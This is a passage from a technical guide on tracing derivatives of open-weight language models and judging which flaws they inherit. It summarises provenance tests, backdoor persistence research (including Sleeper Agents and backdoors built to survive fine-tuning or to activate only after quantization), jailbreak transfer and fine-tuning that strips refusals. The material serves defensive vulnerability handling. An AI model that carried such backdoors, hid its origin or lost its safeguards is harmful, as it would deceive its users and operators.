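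The study's total of 43 flagged children, or 10% of 419, may be too low because of these missing scans. An unscanned child counts as unflagged, whatever its file contains. If Protect AI had scanned *s* of the 419, a complete scan would flag between 43 and 43 + (419 − *s*) children. The study doesn't give *s*. If it were 200, for example, and the unscanned children resembled the scanned ones, a complete scan would flag 21.5% of the 419, or about 90 children.

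So a full scan would flag at least 10%. The share of dangerous files could be lower, because scanners also raise false alarms. The count of 43 is also low because the 419 don't include child models whose makers declared no parent.

### Testing whether two models are independent

When no tag names a model's parent, an investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Models trained separately from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights don't match number by number, even if they share the same architecture and training data.

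It is hard to decide how similar two models must be before concluding that they are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the two models started from independent random weights. Two models trained on the same data therefore still count as independent, as do a model and an imitation trained only on its answers.

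The test relies on an oddity of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute one number, and their order is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle the units, rearrange their connections to match, and get a different file that gives the same answers. If two models are unrelated, then any shuffled version of the first is as likely to resemble the second as the original is. The test goes like this:

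1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say 99 times.
4. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar as the original, add 1, and divide by 100. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

For unrelated models, the original's rank among the 100 versions is random. For a parent and child, each unit still resembles the unit with the same number in the other model, so every shuffle makes the match worse. The p-value is then 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles.

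Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version of the test. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once, and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between paired units. With five units, a parent and child would pair up as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, giving an *r* of 1. An unrelated pair might come out as 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, where the squared differences add up to 26 and *r* is −0.3. Five units are too few to show descent, but a perfect match among thousands is practically impossible by chance. The test combines the results from every layer.

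Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama-7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values they report for related pairs were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, at the limit of what the computer could represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B.

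The researchers checked for false alarms by training two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. They ran four tests at four stages of training, and only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

Someone who fine-tunes Quillow-8B can easily hide the new model's origin by shuffling its hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but means the units no longer line up with the original's. Zhu and colleagues designed a robust test to handle this. In many language models, each layer has two sets of weights, called the gate and up projections, that must keep their units in the same order. The test pairs up the two models' units once using each set, then compares the pairings. If the models are related, the pairings agree, however much someone has shuffled the units. The p-values in this version no longer have a mathematical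 guarantee, though they behaved properly on 141 unrelated pairs of models. The test still recognised a fine-tuned model after the researchers had retrained any one of its 32 blocks containing these projections from scratch.

The robust test also works on parts of models. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Comparing whole files would miss this relationship because the files differ in size.

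### Recovering the family tree

An independence test can show that two models are related, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base model also fail the test, although neither descends from the other. If Tarnside's fine-tune had a flaw that Quillow-8B lacked, the CNA would need to know which models descend from the fine-tune.

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found a clue to which of two related models descends from the other. The number of outliers among a model's weights tends to grow during pre-training on broad data and shrink during fine-tuning on a narrow task. They measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the weights' distance from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance.

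A set of ten weights might contain four 1s, four −1s, one 3 and one −3. Their average squared distance from the mean is 2.6 and the average fourth power of that distance is 17, so the kurtosis is 17 / 2.6² = 2.5. If fine-tuning shrinks the two outliers to 2 and −2, the kurtosis falls to 1.6. So if one of two related models was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

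The complete method has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, and separate the models into families. Models from different families are much further apart.
2. Within a family, treat short distances as likely links between parent and child.
3. Compute each model's kurtosis, and add a penalty to any link that runs in the wrong direction.
4. Choose the set of links with the lowest total cost in which every model except one has exactly one parent. The exception is the root.

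Suppose that in the invented family the distance is 4.0 between Quillow-8B and Tarnside's fine-tune, 1.5 between the fine-tune and pell's version, and 4.3 between Quillow-8B and pell's version. The tree with the smallest total distance keeps the first two links. If Quillow-8B has the highest kurtosis and pell's version the lowest, the links run in the correct order, from base model to fine-tune to quantized copy. Before comparing the models, the investigator would have to convert pell's 4-bit integers back to ordinary weights.

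Adapters need a different measure of distance. The usual kind of adapter changes each layer by adding a low-rank matrix, which is built from only a few independent patterns. If two adapters each use 8 patterns, a parent and child differ by at most 8, while two siblings can differ by 16. In a set of adapters of varying rank, the method got 78% of links right with the ordinary distance and all of them right with the rank-based one.

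For full fine-tunes, Horwitz and colleagues correctly identified 94% of links, including their direction. Accuracy was 79% in a larger tree with five generations. Quantizing half of the models reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They also tried the method on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and got all but one link right. It placed version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3, but the two are siblings.

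Nearly all of these were image models, and much smaller than Quillow-8B would be. The method requires knowing whether each model came from broad training or specialised fine-tuning. It also compares every pair of models, so covering the 1.5 million on Hugging Face in 2025 would take more than a trillion comparisons. A CNA that only wants the relatives of one model needs fewer, since it can compare that model with each of the others and skip those with a different architecture. In their later work on the atlas, Horwitz and colleagues add rules based on how people use the site, such as patterns in upload times and in quantized copies, which made the search more accurate and reduced the computation it needed.

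### Testing a model that only answers questions

None of this helps with a hosted model, because the investigator has no weights to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test for this situation, based on the assumption that a derivative will agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

1. Collect prompts. The researchers had five language models write unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoided sentences like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish the same way.
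2. Send each prompt to the suspect and to the possible parent, and record only the first token of each answer. The share of prompts on which the two agree is their similarity.
3. Choose control models that do similar work but aren't ancestors of the suspect, and measure how often each of them agrees with the suspect. This shows how much agreement to expect between strangers.
4. For each control, take as the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with this control. Compute a p-value with a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions.
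5. Correct for the number of tests, because with many controls some will look different by luck. The researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* controls and a 5% limit, the smallest must be at most 0.05/*m*, the next at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
6. Conclude that the suspect is a derivative only if every p-value passes.

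Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 prompts to the invented hosted model `tarnside-support`, and it agrees with Quillow-8B on 480 of them. There are three control models, also invented:

| Control | Agrees with the suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 330 of 1,000 | 6.8 | about 0.000000000004 | 0.0167 |
| B | 350 of 1,000 | 5.9 | about 0.000000002 | 0.025 |
| A | 400 of 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

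All three pass, so the investigator concludes that `tarnside-support` comes from Quillow-8B. If control A had agreed on 450 prompts, its p-value would have been 0.09 and the test would have found no descent, even though 480 would still have been the highest score.

When no particular parent is suspected, the test picks the model most similar to the suspect and compares it with all the others. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated this harder version on two collections of models from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of reported parents that are correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test finds.

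| Prompts per model | 100 derivatives of larger models: precision / recall | 383 derivatives of smaller models: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Using more prompts lowered precision because a larger sample can reveal smaller similarities, some of which exist for reasons other than descent, such as similar training data. The researchers got the same accuracy from 500 prompts as from 3,000 by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree.

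Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models. Two medical models may agree often because both know medicine, and if the controls include no medical models, that agreement would look like evidence that the two are related.

### Inherited mistakes

A later retest found that this approach works poorly when models receive prompts in different formats. Base models continue a text, while chat models expect each message in a special format, which changes the first token of the answer. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran the 2025 test on 56 models, each in its usual format. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. It was 0.556, barely better than chance,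 but rose to 0.988 when they sent plain text to every model. Investigators can't always do this, because many hosted services add the chat format themselves.

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses multiple-choice questions, so changes in wording don't affect it. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use the variants that copies share to work out who copied from whom. Right answers are poor evidence of descent because all good models share them. From 3,000 exam questions, the method therefore selects 40 that the source model answers wrongly and confidently, choosing the same answer whatever the order of the options. The selected questions must also be ones for which an unrelated model rarely chooses the same wrong answer.

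The investigator then asks the suspect model the 40 questions, each with its options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's. Across 770 pairs of models, the AUC was 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8% of related ones, including merges, quantized copies and distilled models. In a second experiment, which varied the system prompts and other settings that differ between hosted models, it detected 93.5%.

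The person who builds the test needs detailed access to the source model, which Quillow Labs would have. The suspected descendant must be able to answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Both research teams assume that nobody is trying to evade detection, but someone could try to hide a model's origin by training it to answer the public exam questions differently. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as statistical evidence and advise against relying on them alone.

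A developer can also embed a watermark, a hidden feature that survives in derivatives, before releasing a model. This requires altering the model and cannot help trace models already in circulation. Other work in 2026 uses methods that need no advance preparation. For example, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) provides provenance analysis with provable statistical guarantees.

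### Screening 10,000 models for 100 descendants

Even a 1% error rate produces many errors in a large collection. Suppose the invented CNA uses a test with the rates from the main *Stemma* experiment to screen 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from Quillow-8B.

| | Descendants | Unrelated models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 88 | 99 | 187 |
| Test negative | 12 | 9,801 | 9,813 |
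| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The CNA gets 99 false alarms, and more than half of the models on its list have nothing to do with Quillow-8B. It also misses 12 descendants, and the clinic's model could be one of them. In general, the share of positives that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of descendants in the collection, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Here that is 0.00878 / (0.00878 + 0.0099), or 47%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would be 15%. With 0.1% it would be 90%, if the test could still detect as many descendants. Nobody can confirm such a low rate from the published experiment, which had 672 unrelated pairs. One percent of those is about seven pairs.

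This is also why the 2025 test's precision of 90% to 95% wouldn't carry over to a search like this one. Every derivative in the first of its two collections had its true parent among the candidates, as did most in the second. A test produces few false positives when nearly all the models it checks descend from one of the candidates.

This problem affects weight comparisons far less. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 10,000 tests below 5%, the CNA could require a p-value below 0.000005. The related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude below that threshold. The simple shuffling test would need about 200,000 shuffles per pair to reach it, so the CNA would need the faster version.

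The two kinds of test work well together when the weights are public. If each model is 16 GB, downloading all 10,000 would require 160 TB. The CNA could instead ask every model the questions, perhaps through a service that already runs them, and download only the 187 that test positive, about 3 TB. Comparing the weights would then rule out nearly all of the 99 false alarms, but it wouldn't find the 12 missed descendants. For hosted models, the CNA would have to follow up by asking the provider.

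### Models with several parents

The search by tags handles a merged model correctly as long as its maker lists all the parents. The program adds the model if any of its parents is already on the list, and skips it if it appears again through another parent.

Methods that infer a tree from weights have trouble with merged models, because a tree allows only one parent per model. Suppose a merge takes 30% of each weight from Quillow-8B-Support and 70% from another fine-tune, Quillow-8B-Legal. If the two parents are a distance of 10 apart, the merge is 7 from the first and 3 from the second, so the method would link it only to Quillow-8B-Legal. People usually merge models that share a base, as these two do, so the merge would still appear among the descendants of Quillow-8B. But if the flaw first appeared in Quillow-8B-Support, the CNA would miss the merge.

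Using queries to search for an unknown parent has a similar gap. The test reports a parent only if the suspect model's outputs agree with that parent's significantly more than with any other model's. If the suspect is an equal merge of two candidates, neither might stand out from the other, and the test could report no parent.

Merges are too common to ignore. In the atlas, Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models, and merged models often become more popular than their parents. The paper on the 2024 method included a preliminary experiment on finding both parents of a merge but left a full solution to later work. A year later, the atlas still listed models with several parents as a largely unexplored problem.

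### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student can be smaller than the teacher, have a different architecture, and share none of its weights. Suppose Tarnside, an invented company, collects 500,000 answers from Quillow-8B-Support and uses them to train another company's small base model.

The `base_model` tag would correctly name the other company's model. None of the four relation types covers a teacher model, so Quillow-8B-Support would appear, if at all, in the description of the training data. A comparison of weights with Quillow-8B-Support would find the two models independent. That is correct by Zhu and colleagues' definition, but it does not rule out that one model taught the other.

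Tests based on queries have a better chance of detecting distilled models because they measure imitation. *Stemma* counted distilled models as relatives in its experiments. But two students of the same teacher may also resemble each other, as may two unrelated models trained on answers from the same popular chatbot, so a high score doesn't prove that one model descends from the other.

That matters less to a CNA than it would in a licence dispute, where the question is who copied whom. A model that shares Quillow-8B's unusual mistakes is worth testing with the hidden phrase, whether it got them from Quillow-8B's weights or from its answers.

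## Which flaws survive fine-tuning, quantization and merging

Even with a complete list of the 300 invented models that descend from Quillow-8B, the CNA can't mark them all as affected. A derivative keeps some parts of its parent and replaces others, so whether it has the parent's flaw depends on whether that flaw is in the weight file's format, the scripts and settings that come with the file, or the weights. A derivative can also have a flaw that its parent lacks.

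### Code hidden in weight files

PyTorch's older file format uses pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and it can include almost any command, unlike a Safetensors file.

If an attacker hid a command in the pickle file of Quillow-8B, an invented model, the command would run and compromise Tarnside's computer when Tarnside loaded the model for training. Tarnside's training program would later write a new file from the weights in memory. If that was a Safetensors file, the fine-tune would not contain the command, although it would inherit nearly everything Quillow-8B had learned.

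Saving the fine-tune as another pickle file is a less reliable way to remove an attacker's code. The program would probably omit the attacker's command from the new file, but an attacker can also attach code to the loaded model itself, and a pickle file can still carry that code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that some fine-tunes of flagged models keep the unsafe format.

Converting a pickle file to Safetensors protects only the people who load the new file. Model makers often leave the old pickle file in the repository for compatibility. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that in March 2025, about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. These figures don't show which file people loaded, so a CNA can't assume that a repository with a Safetensors file is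 safe for everyone who uses it.

PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which was affected by CVE-2025-32434, has been the default since version 2.6. Its benefit is limited because it can't load some models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the mode couldn't load. The maintainers of the flair library turned it off so that their users' models would still work.

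### Scripts and chat templates

Some models have an architecture that the standard libraries don't include, so their makers publish Python scripts with the weights. To run such a model, a user has to set the option `trust_remote_code`, which lets the scripts run with the same access to the computer as any other Python program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

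Converting the weights to Safetensors leaves these scripts unchanged, because they are separate files. Common scanners can also miss them. Siddiq and colleagues tried several tools that inspect model files for malicious code, including PickleScan, and none reported a problem in the scripts that run on loading. Tools that analyse source code did report some. One of them, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned a minor style issue, so the 7.7% is a poor estimate of how many are dangerous.

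A fine-tune usually has the same architecture as its parent, so its maker is likely to copy the parent's scripts along with any flaw in them. The flaw goes away if the maker fixes the script, or if a library adds support for the architecture, making the script unnecessary. Scripts can also add a flaw to a model that had none. For example, someone could copy a harmless model, change the code but not the weights, and publish the result as an improved version.

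The same can happen with plain text. A chat template is a pattern that arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the single stream of text that a model reads. GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, and programs load it automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that anyone can change the template with ordinary editing tools. If the volunteer pell published the invented 4-bit model as a GGUF file, the file could contain a flawed template that neither Tarnside nor Quillow Labs used. A later change to the template would change a digest of the whole file but not a digest of the weights alone.

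### Backdoors in the weights

The maker of a fine-tuned model can leave out a script more easily than a backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that contain the backdoor, and the maker's training examples almost never include the trigger, so training doesn't directly correct the model's response to the trigger. The backdoor fades only if other changes to the weights happen to disturb it.

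Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from a model. Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that backdoors in pretrained language models could survive it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appeared. The behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

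The *Sleeper Agents* experiments used training meant to make a model safer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the case of the fictional Tarnside, which only wants a model that answers customers' emails.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models. When code contained a certain comment, the models tried to send a credentials file to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary programming tasks, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. Training on examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left.

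*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a much more persistent backdoor. Its models handled customer service with software tools or browsed the web, and they leaked private data when they encountered the trigger. Fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples hardly weakened the backdoor. For the web browsing models, these examples came from the same dataset the researchers had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed.

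In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues compared simple backdoors with ones they had designed to last. They fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean examples of the task they had poisoned, then on programming and mathematics.

| Experiment | Size of model | Success rate before | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 billion weights | 100% | 8%, then 7% after reinforcement learning |
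| | 7 billion | 100% | 20%, then 20% |
| | 30 billion | 100% | 7%, then 8% |
| Cui and colleagues, simple backdoor | 0.5 billion | 100% | 70%, then below 30% after the second round |
| | 1 billion | 87% | 4%, then 2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 46% | 0%, then 0% |
| Cui and colleagues, designed to last | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 100% | 100%, then 99% to 100% |
| *Malice in Agentland*, customer service | 3 and 7 billion | Near 100% | Above 90% |

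The experiments differ in their tasks, triggers and training data, so they can't show why one backdoor nearly vanished and another didn't. A backdoor's success rate at release is a poor guide to how well it will survive further training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds under the same kind of clean training, depending on how the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean examples.

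An attacker's effort matters more. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened their backdoor before handing the model over, its success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 7% to 37% on the largest. Careful developers often mix some of a model's old training examples into the new ones so that it doesn't forget earlier skills, but this can accidentally preserve a backdoor too. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, a backdoor designed to last worked 67% of the time after training without the old examples and 100% of the time with them.

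Ordinary quality checks don't reveal whether a flaw has survived. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoored model fine-tuned to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, but the model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

Even a backdoor that works only 7% of the time is a problem, because an attacker can try more than once, and it is easy to miss in a test. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), and a tester would need 42 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once. A CNA that tries a known trigger on a derivative a few times and gets normal answers therefore has little evidence that the backdoor is gone.

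### Backdoors that only show up after fine-tuning

A backdoor can also show up less often in a parent model than in a model fine-tuned from it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then fine-tuned them on only clean data to be assistants that type commands on a computer. The base models rarely showed the backdoor because they had not yet learned to hold a conversation in the assistant's format. The backdoor appeared after fine-tuning taught them that format.

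After all training, the more successful of two kinds of trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in models with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. The other trigger worked on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if the attack worked at least once in 32 tries, so these rates are higher than single-try rates would be. A prompt on which the attack worked in only 2% of tries would count as a success 48% of the time.

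Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but Zhan and colleagues found no clear trend with size. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the simple backdoors faded most in the two larger models. A CNA therefore can't infer much from a derivative's size.

*Watch your steps* (2025) deals with models deliberately made to behave well until a user fine-tunes them. A test of the base model would find nothing, and the people at risk would be those who made or downloaded a derivative.

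### Deliberate attempts to remove a backdoor

A developer who suspects that a model has a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can install a second, known backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the original. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tried this 115 times on a model with 8 billion weights.

Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. The rest persisted, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed almost all of those that remained. When a model had several hidden backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them, and the second step removed most but not all of the rest.

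A flaw can have different effects in a derivative than in the original model, which can mislead testers. Suppose a hidden phrase made an invented model, Quillow-8B, reveal customers' addresses, but made a derivative delete files instead. A tester who checked the derivative only for leaked addresses would wrongly conclude that the flaw was gone.

### Adversarial prompts that carry over

The invented phrase in Quillow-8B may be an accidental weakness, like those that jailbreaks exploit, rather than one somebody planted. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often jailbreaks for a parent also work on its fine-tunes. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on five datasets of general instructions, programming or mathematics. They then searched for prompts that got a parent to answer 100 harmful requests, and tried those prompts unchanged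 on its fine-tunes.

The results depended on the method used to find the prompts. With an older standard method, between 9% and 40% of the prompts worked on both the parent and its fine-tunes, depending on the parent. With a method designed to find prompts that carry over, the figure was 63% to 89%. The subject of the fine-tuning made little difference. For Llama 2-7B, between 66% and 78% of these prompts worked on each of the five fine-tunes.

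The researchers also tried different ways of making a derivative, all with the same dataset of general instructions and the more successful kind of prompt:

| Kind of derivative | Average for the eight parents | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune at 16 bits | 75.1% | 62% and 83% |
| Adapter | 77.0% | 66% and 85% |
| Fine-tune with further training on human preferences | 66.9% | 54% and 76% |
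| Fine-tune quantized to 8 bits | 76.3% | 62% and 86% |
| Fine-tune quantized to 4 bits | 73.5% | 57% and 82% |

Only the extra training on human preferences helped noticeably, and two-thirds of the prompts still worked afterward. Each percentage for a single model comes from 100 requests, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

These high rates come from attacks optimised to carry over. An accidental discovery like the invented phrase might carry over less often, perhaps at rates closer to the older method's 9% to 40%. The experiments also tested harmful requests, not instructions hidden in documents, so they are only a rough guide to the Quillow flaw. They justify testing each derivative, but not marking it as affected without a test.

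Unrelated models can also share this type of flaw. Prompts that Tan and colleagues found on one family often worked on fine-tunes from another, in many cases more than 60% of the time. They usually worked best within the family, but prompts from Qwen-7B worked better on a fine-tune of DeepSeek-7B than on Qwen-7B's own. If the CNA tested only the descendants of Quillow-8B, it could miss unrelated models with the same weakness.

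### Fine-tunes that refuse less

A fine-tuned model can also lose a protection that its parent had. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can weaken those refusals. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them. It also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small number of deliberately harmful examples bypassed the safety training of large commercial-grade models.

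Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. When Tan and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to parent models and their fine-tunes, both refused nearly all of them. The fine-tunes of the two Llama 2 models refused every one. The researchers trained on each dataset only once and made only small changes to the weights, which may have helped preserve the refusals. A maker can't tell from these results whether a different dataset or longer training would be as harmless.

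The only dependable way to check whether a fine-tune has kept its parent's safeguards is to repeat the parent's safety tests on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists fine-tuning that removes safeguards as a vulnerability in its own right and recommends regression tests, which compare a model's behaviour before and after a change. For example, if the invented model Quillow-8B refused to reveal medical records but Tarnside's fine-tune of it, Quillow-8B-Support, did not, the vulnerability record should list Tarnside's model as the affected product.

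### Models that behave badly only once quantized

Quantization usually preserves most of a model's behaviour, including its flaws. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved a model's trustworthiness, though good scores on ordinary tasks could hide remaining risks. Ordinary backdoors also survive quantization, at least in small image classifiers. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor that worked 94.9% of the time at 32 bits still worked more than 90% of the time at 8 bits, and its success rate remained high at 4 bits. The classifier's accuracy on its normal task suffered more, falling from about 83% to 76% at 4 bits.

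In the same experiments, the researchers trained a second classifier so that its backdoor would work only after quantization. At full precision, the classifier was as accurate as the first and resisted the trigger. At 8 bits, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes language models that pass safety checks at full precision but behave maliciously once quantized. Whether the attack works depends on the model and the quantization method, so two people who quantize the same parent model differently could get one harmful file and one harmless one. In *Watch your steps*, 4-bit quantization of a model with 1 billion weights also triggered behaviour that was meant to be triggered by fine-tuning, but 8-bit quantization did not.

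In the invented family, this could make pell's file dangerous even if Quillow-8B-Support passed every test and pell did nothing wrong. The attacker would have planted the flaw in a parent's weights. Tarnside's customers would be safe because they run the model at 16 bits, but the clinic would not. An affected entry would have to name the 4-bit file. Preferably, it would also name the quantization method, because others might have used it.

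A maker who tests only the full-precision model will miss such a flaw, so the safest course is to test the exact file that people will run. *Watch your steps* suggests that testing a 4-bit copy can also expose a flaw that otherwise appears only after fine-tuning. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a possible repair, which adjusts the full-precision weights so that they stay close to the harmless model after quantization, without retraining the model from scratch.

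### Adapters

An adapter leaves its parent's weights unchanged, so it might inherit more flaws than a full fine-tune does. The jailbreak results weakly support this. Adapters did at least as badly as full fine-tunes for all eight parents, but the gap was never more than four percentage points. An adapter still changes how the whole model behaves, so it could weaken a backdoor in the parent even though the parent's weights are intact.

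Adapters can also introduce flaws. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that training an adapter was an efficient way to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* is about a disguised adapter that takes over a model its user had good reason to trust. A scan of the parent model wouldn't find such flaws, because they are in the adapter.

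If a flaw came from an adapter, the user can remove the adapter to restore the original model, unless somebody has already merged the two into one set of weights.

### Merges

There is much less evidence about merging, so a CNA has to reason from the arithmetic. Suppose a weight in the invented Quillow-8B is 0.50. Tarnside's fine-tuning raises it to 0.90 and also creates a flaw. Quillow-8B-Legal, another invented fine-tune, leaves the weight at 0.50. A merge that takes 30% from Tarnside's model and 70% from Quillow-8B-Legal has a weight of 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62, which keeps 30% of Tarnside's change.

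A model's response to a trigger can switch abruptly, so merging in 30% of the change from a flawed parent might have no effect, or it might be enough to reproduce the flaw. The share taken from that parent gives some indication of the risk, but only a test can show whether the merged model has the flaw.

A flaw in Quillow-8B itself would be more likely to survive. Both fine-tunes started from its weights, and averaging keeps whatever they still have in common. If only one of them had lost the flaw, the result would again be uncertain. A merge might also behave in ways neither parent does, because nobody trained that combination of weights.

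### Flaws against transformations

The table gives the most likely outcome for each type of flaw. "Inherited" means the derivative will probably have the flaw to some degree. The last column assumes the conversion leaves every weight unchanged. Where a cell cites no source or measurement, the outcome is inferred from how the transformation works.

| Flaw | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Quantization | Merging | Conversion to Safetensors |
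|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Uncertain: depends on the new file's format | Inherited: the user still loads the parent's file | Removed if the new file is GGUF or Safetensors | Uncertain: depends on the new file's format | Removed, unless people load the old file (*PickleBall*) |
| Flawed loading script | Inherited if the maker copies the script | Inherited: the parent's script still runs | Removed in GGUF, which has no place for scripts | Inherited if the maker copies the script | Inherited: the script is a separate file |
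| Flawed chat template | Uncertain: the maker may copy or replace it | Uncertain: the maker may supply a new one | Newly introduced if someone edits the GGUF file (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*) | Uncertain: the maker has to choose one | Inherited: only the weight file changes |
| Backdoor in the weights | Uncertain: 7% to 20% success in one experiment, above 90% in another | Newly introduced if the adapter is malicious, otherwise uncertain | Inherited: above 90% at 8 bits in image classifiers | Uncertain: depends on the shares and the parents | Inherited: same weights |
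| Weakness to certain prompts | Inherited: 62% to 83% of optimised prompts (Tan and colleagues) | Inherited: 66% to 85% | Inherited: 57% to 86% for quantized fine-tunes | Uncertain: more likely if all parents have it | Inherited: same weights |
| Weakened refusals | Newly introduced in some cases, though Tan and colleagues saw almost no change | Newly introduced: Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023 | Uncertain: 4 bits "largely preserves" trustworthiness | Uncertain: depends on the parents | Inherited: same weights |
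| Bad behaviour only at low precision | Uncertain: training may disturb it | Uncertain: the adapter may mask it | Newly introduced, depending on the method (*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*) | Uncertain: averaging may disturb it | Inherited, but still inactive |

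## Marking each derivative affected, unaffected or unknown

The CNA in the worked example now has a list of descendants and a rough idea of which flaws each kind of derivative keeps. For most of the descendants, it still needs a test and somewhere to publish the result. The maker of a derivative usually can't edit the CVE record, but can publish a separate statement in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format.

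### The four VEX statuses

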